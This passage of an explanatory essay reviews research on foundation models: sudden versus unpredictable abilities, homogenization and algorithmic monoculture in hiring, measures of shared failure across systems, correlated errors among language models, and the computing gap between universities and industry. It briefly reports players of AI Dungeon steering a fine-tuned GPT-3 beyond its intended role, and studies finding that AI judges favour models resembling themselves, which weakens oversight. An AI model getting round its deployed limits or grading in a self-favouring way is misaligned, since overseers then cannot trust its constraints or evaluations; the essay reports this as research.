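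But suddenness and unpredictability are separate properties. The networks in the grokking experiments improved suddenly, but the length of the delay depended regularly on the amount of data. In the percolation experiments, shifts in the timing of a sudden improvement were also predictable. An ability can also grow smoothly without anybody expecting it. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger language models were better at recommending films, with hardly any training for it. Even without a jump in performance, it was surprising that a text predictor could do this at all.

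People can type anything into a language model, so some of its abilities remain unknown until someone asks for them. This makes it hard to know what a model can do, and it is a more lasting problem than sharp jumps in test scores. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found ways to make it discuss any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3. A better scoring rule would not have warned the makers, because they were not testing whether players could do this.

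The critics also chose their smoother metrics after the jumps were public. Showing that GPT-3's arithmetic had improved gradually is different from predicting in 2019 that a text predictor would learn to add. A new metric also can't change whether anyone foresaw in-context learning, the Stanford report's main example.

Steinhardt worried that a feared ability such as hacking could appear before anyone had time to respond. If testers record only whether an attack succeeds, they may get little warning before the first success. Counting how many steps of the attack a model completes could give them earlier warning. It would not always do so, because in Du and colleagues' experiments even the probability of the right answer stayed flat until the threshold.

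## What is homogenization, and whom can it harm?

Like "emergence", "homogenization" has more than one meaning in the Stanford report. In the introduction, Bommasani and colleagues use it for applications that come to rely on the same methods or models. In the chapter on the ethics of scale, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and eight co-authors warn of "consistent and arbitrary rejection, mis-classification, or ill-treatment" of individuals and call this homogenization. Critics of the report's education chapter noticed the difference and explained in a footnote which meaning they were using.

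Developers can share a method, as when they all use Transformers, or a model, as when they all adapt BERT. Two companies that each train a Transformer on their own data share only the method. Outcomes may also be shared, when many systems treat the same person the same way. This doesn't require a shared model, since two banks could train separate models on the same credit records and turn down the same borrowers. Two banks could also adapt the same model and still turn down different borrowers.

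### One fix or one flaw

According to the introduction, both improvements and flaws in a shared model carry over to every application built on it. Creel and her co-authors compare the model to a part used in many cars or airplanes, where one fault can cause failures in all of them. They conclude that developers of widely used foundation models have a greater duty of care than people who build a standard model.

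The ethics chapter also argues that sharing a model can concentrate the harm from bias on the same people. Separately built systems have different faults, so someone treated badly by one may do better with another. Systems built on a shared model can all repeat the same mistake, "compounding injustices rather than distributing them". The chapter's example of a shared perspective is BERT, whose similarity judgments are Anglocentric by default, according to one study. Applications in other countries could inherit this bias without their developers noticing.

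Competition between models may not solve the problem if they learn from the same data. Different networks trained on ImageNet's photographs often learn the same shortcut of recognizing cows partly by the green grass behind them. The chapter expects something similar from models trained on the same public web text, but calls for research on how far it happens. It also says that homogenization "is not inevitable", since developers could include more perspectives in the data or have a model answer in the voices of different kinds of people.

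### Two firms and one algorithm

The chapter takes the term "algorithmic monoculture" from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Earlier writers had compared a shared algorithm to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The comparison suggests that the algorithm is a good choice until something unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether a shared algorithm could do harm even under ordinary conditions.

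In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, every job applicant has a true value to employers, which nobody can see. Two firms each have one job to fill. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or buy a ranking from a vendor, which gives every customer the same one. Both kinds of ranking contain random errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan define social welfare as the total value of the people hired, which leaves out what the job is worth to the applicant.

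In a simpler example of the trap, suppose three applicants are worth 10, 2 and 0. The manager at each of the two firms ranks them correctly 80% of the time and exactly backwards 20%, and the two managers make their mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the applicants correctly 88% of the time and exactly backwards 12%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the best two applicants when it is right and the worst two when it is wrong. The expected total is

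0.88 × 12 + 0.12 × 2 = 10.80

If both firms rely on their managers, both managers are right 64% of the time, and the firms again hire the best two. When only one manager is right, which happens 32% of the time, the firms hire the best applicant and the worst. Both managers are wrong 4% of the time. The expected total is

0.64 × 12 + 0.32 × 10 + 0.04 × 2 = 10.96

The less accurate method produces better hires overall. The firms still have a reason to switch:

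| Choice | Expected value for each firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their managers | 5.48 | 10.96 |
| One uses the algorithm | 6.01 for that firm, 5.21 for the other | 11.22 |
| Both use the algorithm | 5.40 | 10.80 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both firms adopt it and end up worse off than when they used their managers. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's trip longer because each driver picks the route that looks fastest.

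The loss comes from missing the best applicant more often. Two managers miss this person only if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, while firms sharing the algorithm do so 12% of the time. But the managers hire the worst applicant 36% of the time, compared with 12% for the algorithm. That difference would matter more if the middle applicant were worth 6 instead of 2. The shared algorithm would then lead to hires worth 14.80 on average, compared with 13.68 for the managers. With the original values, the trap exists only if the algorithm is right between about 86% and 90% of the time. Above that range, the firms do better by sharing the algorithm. Below it, a firm whose competitor used the algorithm would do better to keep its manager.

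Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the trap can occur whenever two conditions hold. The first is that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less accurately, because better applicants are then left over. The second is that a fresh ranking has value even if it is no more accurate than the old one. They give the example of a committee that has hired its first choice and has a second job to fill. If the second condition holds, the committee should rank the remaining candidates again instead of hiring the next name on its list.

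They show that both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, sharing makes no difference. With 15 applicants and a certain kind of random error, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The losses in their numerical examples are small. With three firms and four applicants, each firm got an average value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, sharing reduced the total value by about 4%.

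A later theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), also gives reason to doubt that the overall loss is large. It derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when every firm acts in its own interest. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare" in markets that fit its model, but leaves open whether this holds under other models.

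Applicants may even benefit on average. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) studied a market with many firms and applicants. A shared algorithm led firms to choose worse applicants, all else equal, but more applicants got their first choice of employer. It also reduced the advantage of people who send more applications, presumably because an extra application no longer gets a separate evaluation. Some individuals were still worse off, depending on their value to employers and how much risk they were willing to take. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that agreement between employers' rankings makes the market more efficient, but that inequality can grow if employers agree more closely about one group than about another.

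### Rejected once or everywhere

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's total, hired applicants are interchangeable. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by Creel and the University of Virginia law professor Deborah Hellman, considers the person who keeps being turned down. Creel and Hellman posted a first draft in February 2021, six months before Creel's chapter appeared in the Stanford report.

They first argue that an employer who rejects a qualified person for an arbitrary reason usually does not wrong that person. Suppose a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, a rule that doesn't help the firm find good workers. A rejected applicant who complains is claiming that the firm has a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, but a firm doesn't owe applicants that. A firm that rejects someone because of race does wrong them, but the wrong is discrimination, which can even serve the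 firm's aims. A firm that advertised one set of criteria and used another may have broken a promise.

Now suppose most employers use the same software. Creel and Hellman imagine that the few graduates of Williams College in its training data all happened to be bad employees, so the software rejects everyone who went there. Most employers would then reject even a graduate with excellent qualifications. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting people out of most jobs or loans damages their lives enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even if a rule helps employers, that may not be enough to justify the exclusion. The wrong is worse when the exclusion is more complete and the opportunity matters more.

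Shared software can make it more likely that every employer wrongly rejects the same applicant, even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. On average, the applicant gets one wrong rejection whether or not the employers share software. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is about 1 in 3,000. If they use the same software and so make the same errors, the chance is 1 in 5.

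Ordinary fairness tests compare groups, so they may miss a person who is misjudged repeatedly. A hiring system can select the right share of women and still misjudge the same woman everywhere she applies. Creel and Hellman call such a person an "algorithmic Job", after the man in the Bible who suffers without deserving it. They cite a report that more than a third of the hundred largest US companies used the same screening company, HireVue. As in the ImageNet case, different suppliers may also share data. For example, many medical AI systems relied disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York.

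They recommend breaking up algorithmic monopolies and adding some randomness to decisions. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One classifier picks all of them except Juan, and another picks all except Alice. Both make one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If each employer chooses a classifier at random for every decision, both Alice and Juan will get some interviews. Employers lose little this way, but it can't help someone whom every available classifier rejects.

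The weakest point in Creel and Hellman's argument is the step from one rejection to many. They say that defending it fully would take a separate article or book, and they rely on several existing theories based on the value of people's freedom, their chance to develop their abilities, or their equal standing in society. A skeptic could also ask who has done wrong if no single employer has. The best reply is probably that the software company and the state are responsible, because they can see the combined effect and act on it.

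### Teaching and research

Homogenization can also affect what people learn. The report's education chapter suggests training models on lecture videos from online courses and on programmers' feedback to each other on the forum Stack Overflow. Its critics objected that these sources would spread particular ideas about good teaching to every classroom. Research suggests that students learn less from watching lectures than from active practice, and Stack Overflow's culture drives away some beginners and women. A model that comments on essays might push students toward the dominant variety of English. In many places, the public debates what schools should teach, but teachers who receive a finished model can only decide how to use it.

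The critics relied mostly on history. Supporters of massive open online courses, which are free university courses on the internet, had promised education to people around the world who could not afford it, but most of those who used and finished the courses were already well educated and lived in rich countries. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a recorded lecture is the same for everyone, whereas a model can change its language and examples for each student. So the critics would need to show that students and teachers accept the model's defaults.

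*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) examines how shared methods affect research itself. It focuses on the Transformer rather than on foundation models, and notes that one can exist without the other. AlphaFold, for example, is a Transformer that predicts protein structures, but it is not meant to be adapted to other tasks.

They accept that the shared design has benefits, such as letting people who work on images borrow ideas from papers about language. But they don't think it resembles unification in physics, where a theory such as the kinetic theory of gases explained several separate laws. Researchers used Transformers for many tasks without being able to explain why the design worked on any of them.

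It was also unclear whether a model that does many tasks uses the same internal mechanisms for all of them. Bommasani and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from one model with a few shared mechanisms to many separate models combined into one. This affects the report's argument about flaws, because a fault in a shared mechanism could appear in every task, while a fault in a separate one might affect only the tasks that use it. Repairs could be similarly broad or limited.

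Fishman and Hancox-Li worried most that the field could get stuck with one approach. Years of work on software and techniques for neural networks made it easier to continue with them, so anyone who tried something else started with worse tools and fewer colleagues. Fishman and Hancox-Li cited a 2022 study as evidence that a method's success doesn't always mean it is better. Researchers added some recent design improvements to convolutional networks, the older standard for images, and the updated networks were competitive with Transformers on large image datasets. If scientists in other fields all use one kind of model, they also lose the chance to check a result by reaching it in a different way.

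This resembles Malik's worry that AI researchers will miss the next big idea. That worry is hard to test, and Fishman and Hancox-Li say the only way to know whether another approach would do better is to put about as much time and energy into it.

They also expect engineers to consult fewer specialists if one design seems to work everywhere. For example, someone who adapts an image model for a language product may never speak to a linguist, who could have warned them about dialects. A general model also gives whoever controls it influence over more areas of life.

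### What each side would need to show

A shared model may be more accurate, since a company that serves thousands of customers can spend more on it. Supporters would need to show, in real use rather than on a benchmark, that this advantage is large enough to make up for the lost second opinions, as an algorithm that is right more than 90% of the time does in the hiring example. Critics need to show that decisions made without a shared model would be independent, since managers often share prejudices and look at the same degrees and test scores. If an industry already turns away the same people, a shared algorithm may change little, and a better one could help them.

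Shared models may also be easier to audit, because many people can examine the same model. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept this for openly published models, but mention the Log4j flaw, a weakness in widely used open-source software, as a warning. If everyone misses a fault, it remains in every system that uses the shared model or software. The auditing argument is weaker still for models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI did not release for others to inspect.

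To repair faults in a shared model, its developer and the companies that adapt it need to exchange information. Creel and her co-authors recommend that companies publicly report faults in their adapted models, as programmers list bugs in open software on GitHub, so that complaints about different products could reveal a common cause. They also want every adapted model to carry a label naming the model and data behind it, like the label on packaged food. Even then, a company that keeps using an old copy won't benefit from the developer's repair. Supporters of shared models would need to show that companies update, and how quickly.

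The most important unknown is how much variety adaptation restores. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a lot, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, but companies that fine-tune in similar ways may still end up with similar errors. Supporters would need to show that the adapted systems make mistakes about different people, and critics that systems from different companies fail the same people more often than chance and the difficulty of their cases would explain.

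## Do systems built on the same models fail together?

In 2021, the worry that shared models would fail the same people rested mostly on theory and hypothetical cases. The following year, five contributors to the Stanford report gave researchers a way to measure the problem. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which particular people get a bad outcome from every system they deal with. The paper concentrates on complete exclusion because, as Creel and Hellman had argued, it does far more damage than a single rejection.

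### The measure

The measure starts with the share of people whom every system fails, which the researchers call the rate of systemic failure. A failure can be a wrong answer or a rejection. Inaccurate systems will all fail some people by coincidence, so the researchers divide this share by the one they would expect if the systems' errors were independent:

*H* = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × ... × *f*ₖ)

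Here *f*₁ is the share of people the first system fails, *f*₂ is the share the second fails, and so on. A value of 1 means the systems fail the same people as often as they would by chance.

Suppose three banks' systems each wrongly turn down 20% of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly turn down the same 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants. If a researcher finds that all three wrongly turned down the same 5%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 5 / 0.8, or about 6. If the banks make identical mistakes, they all turn down the same 20%, and the ratio reaches its maximum of 25.

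Dividing by the rate expected by chance lets researchers compare sets of systems that differ in accuracy, but the ratio doesn't show how many people are failed by all of them. If three systems each fail 2% of people, all three would fail the same 8 people in a million by chance. If they instead fail the same 100 in a million, the ratio is 12.5. That is twice the ratio in the bank example, although these systems shut out 1/500 as many people. Anyone who uses the ratio therefore also needs the share of people whom every system fails.

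Bommasani and colleagues also define a version for groups, and their small example shows what it can miss. Alice and Angelique belong to one group, Bob and Bernardo to another. Two systems both misjudge Alice and Bob and get the other two right. If the systems' errors were independent, both would be expected to misjudge a quarter of the people, but they both misjudge half, so the ratio for individuals is 2. The ratio for groups is 1, because each system misjudges half of each group. An auditor who compared the groups would find nothing wrong, which is what Creel and Hellman had feared about ordinary fairness tests.

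### Sharing data and sharing models

The researchers then tested their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with common parts, such as training data or a foundation model, are more likely to fail the same people.

They trained models on records of 1,000 German credit contracts, 21,790 American law students and 3.6 million people in US census surveys. The models predicted different facts about the same person. With the census data, for example, one model predicted whether someone had a job, another whether they had health insurance, and a third how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version, they trained all the models on the same sample of people. In the other, they trained each model on a different sample of the same size from the same source.

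The two versions had almost identical error rates, but the models trained on the same people usually had a higher ratio. On the census data, this gap was clearest when the samples were small. Results were also more homogeneous for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed near 1. The two versions differed only slightly, since both used data from one source, and two real companies could differ much more.

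The tests of shared models gave a less clear answer. The researchers built systems that judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were new networks trained only on the celebrity photographs. Others used CLIP, either by adding a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model (linear probing) or by fine-tuning all of it. The new networks produced the most homogeneous outcomes, followed by linear probing and then fine-tuning. If sharing a model makes outcomes more alike, the new networks should have produced the least homogeneous ones.

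Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the new networks picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training made the other systems less prone to this. On this reading, a foundation model can reduce shared failure by adding variety to a narrow dataset. But the new networks all learned from the same photographs, whereas companies that build from scratch would often use their own data.

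In a second test, the researchers adapted RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify film reviews, news articles, questions from Yahoo and hate speech. These texts had no people in common, so the researchers could compare only texts that mention men with texts that mention women. Linear probing was again more homogeneous than fine-tuning. They also tried BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged, and it did about as well as full fine-tuning. The number of shared parameters evidently doesn't reliably predict how similar the results will be. These findings partly answer how much variety adaptation restores, since companies that adapt one model lightly can expect more shared failures than companies that retrain all of it.

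The ratio is unstable because it depends on rare events. For the celebrity photographs, the researchers had to drop two easier tasks, spotting eyeglasses and neckties, because the systems never all misjudged the same person when all four tasks were included.

### Commercial systems

Most of the same team, now led by Connor Toups and Bommasani, then studied commercial products. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), they used an earlier audit by Lingjiao Chen and others, who had sent the same test items to commercial services every year from 2020 to 2022. The services recognized spoken commands, recognized emotions in photographs of faces, or judged whether a review was positive. Each task had three competing services, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

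On all 11 datasets, the three services failed together more often than chance predicts, and they also succeeded together more often. The share of items that all three got wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%. These were photographs, recordings and reviews, so the figures do not count people. Applying the 2022 ratio to the published error rates gives these results for five of the datasets:

| Test items | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, by chance | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
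|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
| Chinese shopping reviews | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
| Spoken digits (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | About 200 |

The largest ratio comes from the test with the fewest shared failures, about 60 out of 30,000 recordings. The share of failures in common is more useful to a customer than the ratio. On many of the datasets, both other services also failed on about half of the items that the most accurate service got wrong, so switching to a competitor would have helped only about half the time.

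The researchers also looked at what happened when a service improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service cut its error rate on Chinese food-delivery reviews by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 reviews that Baidu and Google also got wrong but began to misclassify 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of reviews all three failed did not change. Almost two-thirds of its corrections were on reviews that both competitors already classified correctly. Across all the improvements in the study, items that both other services got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes a service could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix.

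One possible reason systems fail together is that some items are harder than others. For one set of faces, ten people labeled each photograph, and all three services failed together more often when the labelers disagreed. But they also failed together on some photographs where all or nearly all of the labelers agreed. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the overall pattern only if about a quarter of the items were much harder than the rest, with error rates two to five times the average. They consider this extreme, although it does not seem implausible for noisy recordings and ambiguous faces. Difficulty would also explain why improvements rarely fixed the shared failures.

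Another explanation is that the services shared data or models. The researchers expected this to be part of the reason but could not test it, because the companies disclosed very little about how they built the services. The study therefore shows that competing products failed together, but not that a common foundation model was responsible.

It also compares models with people. Two models and two board-certified dermatologists had judged 656 images of skin lesions, and biopsies had established which were malignant. The dermatologists' judgments coincided even more than the models' did, which supports the view that decisions made without a shared model are not necessarily independent. But the dermatologists' shared errors did not vary significantly with skin color, whereas the models' did. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance for the darkest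 skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. Because the comparison covers only two models and two doctors, it is a reason to investigate further, not a general finding about medicine.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Public leaderboards store the answers of hundreds of language models to the same questions, which makes a much larger comparison possible. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The 2022 ratio instead measures how often systems are wrong together.

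When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random guessing among them would produce agreement 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

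More accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. An organization that buys its models from several companies may therefore get less variety as the models improve.

The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how often models make the same mistakes. Exam writers choose plausible wrong options, and one is often more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. If an answer key contains mistakes, the best models will also appear to share an error when they are all right. But neither problem explains why models from the same company agree more.

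Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that uses the probability a model gives to each option. They calculate how often two models would agree if each drew its answers from those probabilities, and compare this with the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate:

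similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80%, on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If these two agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A similarity of zero would mean that they agree no more often than independent models would.

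Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to each other. The researchers compared only models from different developers, so the trend does not come only from companies releasing several versions of one model. It was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and hard questions explained little of it.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Shared errors also matter because developers now use language models to grade other language models, a concern the Stanford report did not emphasize. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the graded models, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained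 significant for every judge.

For example, a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. The judge wrongly ranked the small Qwen model higher, since on multiple-choice versions of the questions it had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues explain that a model judging other models' answers marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also marks down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong, so it underrates more accurate models. Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most obvious favoritism, but it may not help much if accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

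Models may also learn less from models that are similar to them. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models in a pair made different mistakes. This correlation weakened a lot once the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy. To show that similarity was the cause, they would need to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

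The main danger is that people will rely on AI judges most when they can no longer check the answers themselves. If the best models share blind spots, several judges could approve the same mistake. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams and does not show how often this happens when a company uses one model to review another's code or medical advice.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also tested the concern about hiring, using real resumes and job descriptions but imaginary employers. Twenty models from five companies scored 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions. In the simulation, several firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its own ranked list.

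If 20 firms each independently interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, and 75% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Using different models thus prevented most of the exclusion, but far more applicants were still excluded than if the firms had decided independently. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, and the calculation does not separate them from good applicants whom the models misjudged.

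The researchers then let each of 30 firms hire one person. Kleinberg and Raghavan had predicted that a shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring, and firms did miss more of the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. But firms did best with the latest models from the five companies. These models resembled each other more than a random selection did, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more here than variety. Hired applicants also got jobs they liked better when the firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg's theory had predicted, because the favored applicants had more offers to choose from.

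A shared model also reduced the benefit of sending many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to be hired if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if the firms shared a model. This helps people with little time to apply for jobs, but it also means that a rejected applicant gains little by trying elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues rated 450 resume-job pairs themselves to decide who the best applicants were, so the results on hiring quality depend on their judgment. Real employers also write different advertisements and have people read at least some of the resumes, which would probably make their decisions less alike.

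### The same river

Language models can also give similar answers when none of them is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as requests for slogans or stories. They chose 100 and had more than 70 models each answer every request 50 times. Then they used another model to turn each answer into a vector and compared the vectors, as CLIP does with images and captions.

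Across the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request was between 71% and 82%. Answers from a single model were also alike. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to the same request was above 80%, even though the settings allowed a lot of randomness. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used some identical phrases to advertise the same phone case. The causes are unclear, though the models may share training data or have been trained on each other's output.

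A percentage like this is hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request have something in common. For example, two advertisements for a phone case will both mention phones and cases. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they acknowledge that this is not a proper baseline.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues made this their main criticism in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Several of them had earlier argued that the sudden appearance of abilities in models could be a product of the scoring method. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sameness comes from answering the same prompt, although some of it remained against a stricter baseline. They also dispute that the metaphors about time fall into two groups, and found that changing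 the prompt reliably made answers more varied. They do not claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

The most useful baseline would be people's answers to the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This makes it less likely that the similarity comes entirely from how researchers measure it. It doesn't show that people who use the models start to think alike, which was the larger fear of Jiang and colleagues.

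### From test items to people

None of these studies followed a real person who applied for several jobs or loans and met a similar algorithm each time. The census models made predictions about people who never heard about them, the commercial services classified test recordings, and the job market was simulated. The studies make harm from shared models plausible, but they don't estimate how many people it has affected.

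Part of the difficulty is that a researcher would have to link one person's results across several companies, which privacy rules may forbid. Comparing groups avoids this problem but can miss the individuals the measure was meant to find. Researchers would also need to know which companies use the same supplier or model, and companies rarely disclose this. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if outside tests found several companies' systems failing the same people unusually often, regulators could use this as grounds for demanding information about what the systems share.

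Even complete records would be hard to interpret. If 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, most will not get one, however the employers choose. A high ratio for rejections could mean that the employers share a faulty algorithm, or that they all correctly rejected applicants who lack a required license. Telling these apart would require an independent assessment of each applicant, like the biopsies for skin lesions, but hiring has no comparable test.

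A good test would also need a comparison with hiring by people. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Patrick Kline and others on large US employers, in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. Because bias varied so much between firms, an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a real chance at another. Researchers could send matched resumes to employers that use the same screening software and to employers that do not, and compare how often every employer in each group rejects the same resume.

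Existing rules do not require anyone to check whether different companies' systems fail the same people. New York City's Local Law 144 makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one employer's software cannot show whether the applicants it rejects were also rejected everywhere else. Toups and colleagues point out that no single company can see the others' decisions or is responsible for the combined result. They want governments to monitor outcomes across companies and to give people whom every system fails a way to seek redress.

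## How far had universities fallen behind industry in computing power?

Toups and colleagues could not see inside the commercial services they tested, and most academics could not build comparable systems to investigate because they lacked the processing power, or compute. This gap between universities and industry had opened well before the Stanford report. Until about 2012, AI researchers mostly used ordinary processors and competed on ideas. Then AlexNet's success at recognizing images showed that graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games, could train much better neural networks. Large companies invested heavily in GPUs and later designed their own specialized chips.

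### Who publishes at the main conferences

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, measured how this affected who publishes at the leading computer science conferences, which matter more in this field than journals. They sorted 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, published from 2000 to 2019, by the authors' employers. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the others covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing.

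Publishing was changing across computer science, so simply comparing the years before and after 2012 could mislead. Ahmed and Wahed instead used a statistical method called generalized synthetic control to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without the rise of deep learning. The method finds the combination of non-AI conferences that best matches each AI conference before 2012 and projects it forward. The effect is the actual number of papers minus the projected number, averaged over the ten AI conferences and the years from 2012.

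| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Estimated effect at AI conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 |

Two checks support the method. It showed no effect on the technology firms' papers at software engineering conferences, and none when the researchers falsely set the date of the breakthrough to 2009.

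The top universities' gains came partly from papers written with companies. A paper with authors from Google and Stanford counted for both groups. The number of papers that firms wrote with universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, compared with 8 for papers that firms wrote alone. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the top universities' gain fell to 18 papers, and universities ranked 51 to 200 also lost ground. They found that Microsoft had published more papers at the AI conferences than all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions in the United States combined.

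The evidence that computing power caused this is weaker. Firms and top universities used terms such as "GPU" more often in their abstracts, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and computational cost. But companies also had more data and were hiring professors away, and these advantages grew over the same years. The data end before GPT-3 appeared, so the study shows how deep learning affected universities before foundation models added to those effects.

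### What GPT-3 cost

In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues report estimates that training GPT-3 cost over $4.6 million and that research and development cost between $11.4 million and $27.6 million. They attribute these to Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post on Lambda's website, shows how the company reached the first figure. He divided the number of operations in GPT-3's training by the theoretical speed of one Nvidia V100 GPU, then multiplied the time by a rental price of $1.50 an hour:

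3.14 × 10²³ operations ÷ 28 × 10¹² operations per second ≈ 355 years

355 years × 8,760 hours per year × $1.50 ≈ $4.7 million

This is a rough estimate that Li made before OpenAI had described its equipment in detail. Real training runs usually reach only part of a chip's theoretical speed, and at a third of that speed the cost would be about $14 million. But the V100 also has special circuits that could in theory run four times faster than Li assumed, although he expected the real gain to be much smaller. OpenAI used a cluster that Microsoft provided and may have paid a different price. The estimate covers a single run and leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the seven smaller versions of GPT-3. Li's post does not explain the figures for research and development.

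Even if the true cost was a quarter of Li's estimate, one training run would have cost more than a million dollars. Money was only part of the problem. GPT-3's parameters take up about 700 gigabytes of memory, and the largest single GPU had 48, so a team needed at least 15 GPUs just to hold the model. It also needed software to split the work among them, and academic groups rarely employ engineers who specialize in that.

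### What outsiders could still study

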